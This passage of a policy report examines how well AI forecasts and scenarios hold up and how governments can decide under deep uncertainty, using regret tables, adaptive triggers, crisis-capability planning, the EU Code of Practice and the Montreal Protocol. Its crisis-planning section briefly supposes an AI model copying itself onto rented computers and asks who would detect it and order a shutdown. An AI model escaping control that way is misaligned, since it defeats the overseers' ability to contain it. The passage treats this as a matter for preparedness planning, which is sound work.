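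The FRI has its own test, ForecastBench. In February 2026, the median superforecaster on its panel expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on it by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Five months later, the institute reported that AI had reached parity with the superforecasters.

In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) disputes what parity means. For some questions, ForecastBench tells each forecaster the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, so a program can do well by copying that price. Of the forecasters with enough answered questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price. After allowing for the number of tests, none, including the superforecasters, did reliably better. Two forecasters who stay close to the market price will score about the same, even if one would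 do much worse without it.

Most questions about structural risk have no such price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions answered so far tend to cover short periods and routine statistics. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in finding fault, but this point is easy to check. For now, AI forecasters seem useful for narrow questions with quick answers, where mistakes would also show up soonest.

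### Forecasts of what AI does to society

Very few forecasts about AI's effects on jobs, elections, concentrated power or conflict include both a date and a probability, and even fewer have reached that date. The questions answered so far in the persuasion tournament covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, clean energy and AI tests, but not jobs or elections. Its question about how many people in rich countries work or look for work will be answered in 2030.

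Some of the best-known claims are too vague to score. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating which jobs machines could do, not how many people would lose their work, so the growth in US employment since then doesn't refute them.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at their job within five years, or perhaps ten. He was much closer about the technology than about the profession. Software did learn to read many scans well, but in 2025 US hospitals offered a record number of training places for radiologists, as Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025).

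Before the many elections of 2024, experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, later found that half of the deepfakes it examined from that year were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. This counts against the more alarming warnings, but the experts gave a ranking, not a probability, so nobody can score their forecast.

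Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), has a similar record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-writers, calls it a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the following four years. It did well on chatbots and how they reason. It also predicted that AI propaganda would become very powerful, but one of the *AI 2027* writers, quoted on the blog Second Thoughts, concedes that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

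There is even less evidence on forecasts of concentrated power. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected openly available models to fade, which would have left fewer people in control of advanced AI. A 2026 forum post with the same title grades eight of his predictions and counts this one as the only clear error, three as on track and four as unsettled.

Respondents to the Epoch AI survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the questionnaire explains some of this underestimate, though probably not all. Respondents also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

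In these cases, forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, and several overestimated how strongly the public, employers or a government would react to it. Jevons and Arrhenius likewise did worst on the parts of their forecasts that depended on other people's choices. But people tend to remember and write about striking mistakes, so these cases are not a fair sample, and we can't use them to estimate how often social forecasts about AI fail.

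The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities, we can't tell whether this record shows good foresight, because a cautious writer could get a higher hit rate by predicting only what is nearly certain.

Causes are also harder to establish in society than in a test. If someone predicts that AI will cut the number of junior programmers by a fifth and the number falls by a fifth, whoever scores the prediction still has to decide how much of the fall was due to AI and how much to other causes, such as interest rates.

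### Why scenarios resist scoring

Planners usually offer a scenario as one possibility among several, so they weren't necessarily mistaken if it doesn't come true. The British government's five scenarios for 2030 contradict each other, so at least four must be wrong in their details.

A scenario can also change what people do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers adopted it as a shared timetable and invested to keep up with it, so the forecast helped make itself true. A warning can make itself less accurate if people act on it. On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project. If legislators responded by slowing AI down,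 *AI 2027* would become less accurate, and its writers would be delighted.

In its August update, the project said its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but nobody will be able to check them directly if governments or companies slow development down. The Delphi panel's estimates that assume no new safety measures have the same problem if such measures are adopted.

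Another difficulty is that adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true, as with the chains in a futures wheel. If each of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from those before it, the whole scenario has a probability of about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). Yet people tend to find a detailed story more believable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union the following year. They asked another group to estimate the probability of both the same break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them is alone (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983).

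However, an outcome can be likely even when every detailed story of how it might happen is unlikely. A family can be very likely to miss a flight, even though any particular sequence of events, such as losing a passport and then queuing at the car park, is improbable. Critics who reject a scenario because one step seems doubtful need to consider whether the same outcome could happen in other ways.

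The FRI tried to avoid these problems by having a panel judge the outcome. For LEAP, it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually say each description fitted best. This gives each scenario a definite result, but the answers are easy to misread. An expert who expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" may be certain that most will choose another scenario. The institute first presented such answers as the probability of each scenario and corrected this after readers objected, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* shows.

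### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Defenders of scenario planning answer that scenarios should be judged by whether people who have worked through them make better decisions, not by accuracy. A fire drill is useful even if the building never burns down. The usual example is the oil company Shell, whose planners had described a sudden rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis. Shell's managers are said to have responded faster than their competitors. But this is weak evidence for a method that thousands of organisations have used, because it is a single success, told mainly by people who took part in it.

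Controlled studies are few and their results are mixed. Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013) reports an experiment in which management students who used scenario planning made better decisions and were less easily swayed by how a problem was worded. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal's *When Providing Optimistic and Pessimistic Scenarios Can Be Detrimental to Judgmental Demand Forecasts and Production Decisions* (2019) reports the opposite effect in a simpler task. Its participants had sales figures to work from, and the scenarios seem to have distracted them. Scenarios may help more when there are no such figures, but neither experiment tested that.

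In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, whose research led to the idea of superforecasters, describes asking experts to imagine in detail how different futures might come about. The experts raised the probability of each future until the total was well over 100 per cent. Planners who want probabilities should therefore check that the figures for competing scenarios add up to no more than 100 per cent.

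*Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) assessed how well large firms prepared for the future in 2008 and looked at their results seven years later. The best-prepared firms were 33 per cent more profitable than average. This is some evidence that foresight helps firms, but well-managed firms may be better at both planning and making money, and the study covered foresight in general, not just scenarios.

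None of these studies involved AI policy, and most decisions about structural risk can't be measured by profit. The case for scenarios in this field is therefore reasonable but largely untested. A government could test it by having some teams draft a policy with scenarios and others without, then asking reviewers to look for weaknesses without telling them which drafts used scenarios.

### What RAND's review recommends

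Sarma and colleagues reviewed how people forecast AGI, which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They conclude that forecasts from several methods have moved earlier and that this shift is meaningful, but that the methods are immature. They rate trends in computing power as a robust signal, but particular dates and economic forecasts as weak ones.

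Definitions account for some of the disagreement. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time for adoption to take. The table lists the main gaps the review identifies.

| Gap | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
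| Small teams build the influential forecasting models, and few outsiders test them | Independent replication, rival models, and critics paid to find out how a forecast could fail |
| Nobody can check AGI forecasts before AGI arrives | Tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away |
| Models soon reach the top scores on tests, or see the answers in training | Lasting funds for independent evaluators who keep renewing the tests |
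| No validated model links what AI can do to social change | Data on adoption and productivity, and models of each sector built with economists |
| Nobody outside the laboratories would see a sudden acceleration coming | Standard measures of how much AI research AI systems do |

The tournaments would show who is good at predicting AI progress, and forecasters can learn from them. In an earlier experiment described in the review, machine learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year, although superforecasters kept underestimating progress. But tournaments may help less than the review expects, because in the persuasion tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost no guide to whose long-run views to trust.

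Language models wrote most of the review's text, with people directing and checking them. The human authors found invented references in the drafts and checked every citation before publication. They say they saw no systematic bias but acknowledge that the models might share blind spots.

For structural risk, the most useful remedy is probably the one that links capability to social change, because the forecasting record is thinnest there. The review also recommends conditional questions about what would happen under different policies. For example, a financial regulator could ask forecasters what share of lenders will depend on a single AI supplier in two years, with and without a rule requiring a second supplier. Only one of the two forecasts will be scored, but the difference between them shows how much the forecasters expect the rule to achieve.

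## How can decisions be made when the future cannot be predicted?

A regulator may have to decide whether to require lenders to have a second AI supplier even if forecasters disagree completely about what the rule would achieve. Planners call it deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on how a system works or how likely its possible outcomes are. The regulator then can't choose the best policy for the most likely future, because nobody knows which future that is.

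Robust decision making is a method for choosing policies when the future cannot be predicted. Its users look for a policy that does tolerably well in many possible futures rather than best in one. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 study for RAND. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the aim is to use computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

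### Choosing by regret

Suppose a government can wait, restrict advanced AI now, or monitor it and act when an indicator passes an agreed level. The table gives invented losses for each policy under slow, steady and rapid AI progress. Waiting causes no loss if progress is slow but leaves the government unprepared if it is rapid. Restricting AI now means the country gives up benefits for little extra safety if progress is slow.

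The figures in brackets are regrets. A policy's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss of any of the policies in the same future. Under rapid progress, for example, restricting AI has the smallest loss, 2, and waiting has a loss of 10, so waiting has a regret of 8.

| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 4 (2) | 10 (8) | 8 |
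| Monitor, with agreed triggers | 2 (2) | 2 (0) | 4 (2) | **2** |
| Restrict now | 6 (6) | 3 (1) | 2 (0) | 6 |

Monitoring is the best policy only under steady progress, but it is never more than 2 worse than the best policy. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret should therefore choose monitoring.

A change in one estimate can change which option is best. If the government responds slowly to its own triggers, the loss from monitoring under rapid progress might be 9 instead of 4. Monitoring's largest regret would then be 7, so restricting AI would be the better choice, with a largest regret of 6. The order changes once the loss from monitoring passes 8, so the government doesn't need an exact figure. It only needs to know whether it could respond fast enough to keep the loss below 8.

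Anyone with rough probabilities can use them to check a decision. The RAND study recommends asking how much the probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion. With a 10 per cent chance of rapid progress, waiting has a lower average loss than monitoring only if the chance of slow progress is above 60 per cent. Two officials who put the chance of slow progress at 20 and 50 per cent can therefore agree not to wait.

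The statistician L. J. Savage, who described the rule of minimising the largest regret, also knew its faults. One is that a single extreme future can determine which policy is chosen, however improbable that future is. Suppose a lobbyist persuades the government to add a future in which waiting and monitoring both lose 20 and restricting AI loses 5. Waiting and monitoring now each have a regret of 15, so the rule now favours restricting AI, no matter how few people believe in that future.

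Lempert and his colleagues try to avoid this by using far more futures and not applying the rule mechanically. A computer varies the assumptions thousands of times and searches for futures in which the favoured policy does badly. People then judge whether those futures are plausible and look for a change to the policy that would help. The researchers would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out an important one, because people can remove the impossible ones later. This advice would have helped the banking regulator that discarded two of its eight scenarios too early.

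But a computer search needs a model of how each policy works in each future, and it will find only the failures that the model can produce. Engineers have good models of floods, but nobody has a validated model of how people lose influence as AI takes over their work.

Robustness also won't appeal to everyone. The RAND study notes that leaders dissatisfied with their position may care most about the few futures in which they could gain a great deal. A company or state that is behind in AI may think this way, and if so, a table of regrets won't persuade it to slow down.

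### Agreeing in advance when to act

Monitoring did well in the table because it let the government change course. A policy designed to do this is called adaptive. It specifies an indicator to watch, a threshold and the action to take when the indicator passes the threshold. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a "safety valve", which ensures that emissions fall but caps the cost of the cuts.

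The Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defences, for example, tracks indicators such as sea level and is reviewed regularly. In 2023, after a ten-year review, the Environment Agency brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

A threshold has to allow for the time it takes to respond. Suppose a regulator wants to stop any one AI supplier from handling more than 50 per cent of lending decisions. The largest supplier's share is growing by 8 percentage points a year, the figures arrive six months late and a new rule takes two years to introduce. The share will grow by 20 points in those two and a half years, so the regulator has to act when the published figure reaches 30 per cent. If the share grows twice as fast, the regulator has to act at 10 per cent, when the supplier may not look dominant.

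The table suggests indicators for the main mechanisms of structural risk. No government has adopted the whole set.

| Mechanism | Indicator | Who could collect it | Action to agree in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races between developers | Time spent on safety testing before each release | Independent evaluators inside the companies | A minimum testing period for every developer |
| Weaker nuclear deterrence | How often a navy can find its own submarines in exercises | Navies and intelligence agencies | Talks with rivals and better concealment |
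| Cyber conflict | Time from the discovery of a weakness to the first attack, compared with the time to install a fix | Cybersecurity agencies | Tighter access to the most capable models |
| Interacting trading programs | Share of trading by AI agents, and how alike they behave in simulations | Exchanges and central banks | Lower trading limits and earlier pauses |
| Many firms using one model | Share of decisions that depend on the largest supplier | Industry regulators | A second supplier or a tested manual fallback |
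| Gradual disempowerment | How well staff perform with the AI switched off | Professional bodies and auditors | Regular practice without AI and funding for trainees |

Some of these figures would be hard to get. A navy won't publish how easily it finds submarines, and developers control the records of their own tests. Reporting is weak even for ordinary incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

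People who know a number will trigger a restriction have a reason to manipulate it. A developer could stretch very little testing over 60 days, so evaluators would need to look at what the tests covered as well as how long they took.

Harms that build up slowly need particular attention because they don't produce incidents. The World Internet Conference report recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for them. Lempert and his colleagues cite psychological research showing that people prefer stories about one dramatic event to stories about slow accumulation. Officials may therefore choose indicators that would detect a cyberattack but forget to measure whether their staff can still do their jobs without AI.

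### Planning for AI crises

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) start from what a government must be able to do in any crisis. Britain's experience with Covid-19 shows why this might be useful. Pandemic influenza topped the country's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for flu did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. Planners can do better by asking practical questions about a scenario, such as who would notice if an AI model copied itself onto rented computers today, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let that agency order a shutdown.

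Mengesha and colleagues collected 28 scenarios about loss of control, concentrated power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To vary the scenarios, they chose three yes-or-no features for each type, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios with each combination. They also listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each scenario, they judged whether each capability would be relevant, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated its effectiveness and side effects.

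A government can then apply different rules to the same ratings. It might favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing much damage, or only those it would need in the worst cases. In a trial with 13 of the capabilities, bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, bringing institutions together qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system ranked first, at 32 per cent. All but one of the 13 usually needed preparation before the crisis.

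These results are tentative because the team did the ratings itself and rated each capability at most twice. If a larger study found the same pattern, a government could begin with coordination, such as naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, before deciding which risks worried it most.

This method covers risks that no single developer controls, because it concerns what states can do and its scenarios include concentrated power. It is less suitable for slow structural risks, because the team preferred scenarios with clear trigger events or tangible harm, which make it easier to say when a crisis has begun. In one scenario about concentrated power, none of the rated capabilities was indispensable. The researchers suggest that their list may be missing a capability, or that emergency response may not be the right way to handle the problem. The method also doesn't specify when a government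 should invest in each capability, so it needs indicators and thresholds from elsewhere.

### Rules for public bodies

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes a framework that is closer to an adaptive policy. It is for ministries, courts, regulators and other public bodies, and should work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Each body would monitor what AI can do and classify its own uses of AI by the kind of risk, the sensitivity of the work and how easily people could reverse a mistake. Certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger stricter limits on access, an independent review, more human oversight or suspension. Each body would also combine several safeguards, plan how staff roles will change, and review all of this every three or six months.

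Xavier's framework could help with gradual disempowerment, because a ministry would have to decide who can override an AI system and what training they need. The ministry could also notice its own dependence on a supplier, but if it reviews only its own contracts, it won't see that 20 others depend on the same company. Somebody would have to combine the results. Xavier leaves the numerical thresholds to each body and hasn't tested the framework. A public body can't stop a race between developers, although a large group of public customers could refuse to buy models that hadn't undergone certain tests.

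### The EU's scenarios

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI comes closest to making developers use foresight. Thirteen independent experts developed this voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies can comply in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but the legal duties behind the code are binding.

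If developers of the most advanced models sign the code, they must identify the systemic risks from each model and write scenarios for each risk. They use the scenarios to work out how harm could occur, then estimate its probability and severity, in numbers or in words. They also define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards that each tier requires. At least one tier must be higher than the current model has reached, and the developer must estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed without reducing it.

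This has all the parts of an adaptive policy, but it applies to one developer's models at a time. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer should also consider trends in AI adoption and the other models on the market, so its scenarios could cover thousands of businesses relying on its model. They are unlikely to cover a race in which the developer speeds up and causes its rivals to do the same.

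Still, the code could weaken a race between AI developers, even though it doesn't describe one. If all the leading developers must meet similar safety requirements before release, none gains much by skipping them. The experts who drafted the safety chapter expected the rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies, which should make enforcement easier.

Those experts also wrote that nobody at the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the rules, had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI and considering what they meant for the office's work. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with technical experience. Such a unit could read all the developers' scenarios together and look for risks that each company had left to the others.

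### Would anyone act on the triggers?

A trigger is most likely to be reached when acting on it is hardest, because a developer that reaches a dangerous threshold first is also ahead of its rivals and has to give up some of that lead to keep its promise. A company can also change a trigger before having to act on it, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge to pause.

Governments do this too. In 1985, the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set yearly limits on the budget deficit and required automatic spending cuts if the government exceeded them. Two years later, Congress relaxed the limits and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. Congress replaced the system in 1990, when the law would have required very large cuts.

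Using the earlier table, suppose that ignoring the triggers under rapid progress leads to a loss of 10, the same as waiting, while acting on them leads to a loss of 4. If the chance of ignoring them is greater than two in three, the average loss exceeds 8, and a government that wants to minimise its largest regret should restrict AI immediately. So monitoring may still be worthwhile when triggers are unreliable, but a government that expects to ignore them shouldn't choose it.

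Uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation harder. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg asked groups to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Groups often succeeded when they knew roughly how much was enough, but almost always failed when the amount was very uncertain, because each person could hope that the others would contribute enough. An exact but slightly arbitrary rule, such as 60 days of testing, may therefore work better than a promise to stop when AI becomes "too dangerous".

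Outside evaluators would make triggers more believable, but every competitor also has to respond when one is reached. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Anthropic's current policy makes a slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. A law that applied to all competitors would remove much of their reason to wait for one another.

Another objection is that planning can become a substitute for action. Lempert and his colleagues warn that decision-makers can "feign adaptivity" to put off hard choices or leave them to somebody else. In 2016, Britain rehearsed its response to a flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, but many of the recommendations had not been fully carried out when Covid-19 arrived. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, advise AI companies to set up processes that ensure risk assessments affect decisions.

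It is fairly easy to tell whether a plan merely postpones action. A serious plan names a person who must act, gives them the money and authority to do so, and includes some measures that start immediately. A ministry that promises to "monitor developments" but can't say what would make it change its policy has chosen to wait.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists were sure what caused the ozone hole. Industrialised countries at first agreed only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of ozone-destroying gases, by the end of the 1990s.

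The treaty was also adaptive. Expert panels had to review the evidence at least every four years, and members could tighten the limits on gases already covered without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Developing countries got more time to comply, as well as help from a shared fund. The treaty also restricted trade in the gases with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive.

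Monitoring has worked even when producers cheated. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen by about 25 per cent since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal production, and emissions fell again.

This is good evidence that governments can agree on costly measures under uncertainty and strengthen them later. But an agreement on AI would be harder. Scientists can detect CFCs in the air without entering a factory, but they can't tell from outside a company whether it skipped a safety test. Manufacturers could also sell substitutes for CFCs, while a company that pauses its best model may have nothing comparable to sell.

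The incentives to cut CFCs also differed from those in an AI race. US government analysis found that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did so, and damaging the ozone layer gave nobody a military advantage. In an AI race, a country that slows down alone may lose power to one that doesn't, so each country needs much stronger assurance that the others will slow down too.

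Trade restrictions may also work differently for AI than they did under the Montreal Protocol. A country could escape the Protocol's restrictions by joining the treaty or following its rules. China had no comparable way to escape the American limits on chip exports, which encouraged it to make its own chips. An AI agreement could instead give access to advanced chips to any country that accepted inspections, although that country's rivals would have to trust the inspectors.

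The treaty's gradual approach is easier to copy. Governments could start by requiring a short wait before developers use a new model for AI research, then review the wait every year and lengthen it if the evidence becomes more worrying. Amodei's plan for such waits is also gradual, as they would start short at Anthropic and become longer by law. Independent evaluators would have to provide the evidence about AI, as air samples do for CFCs.
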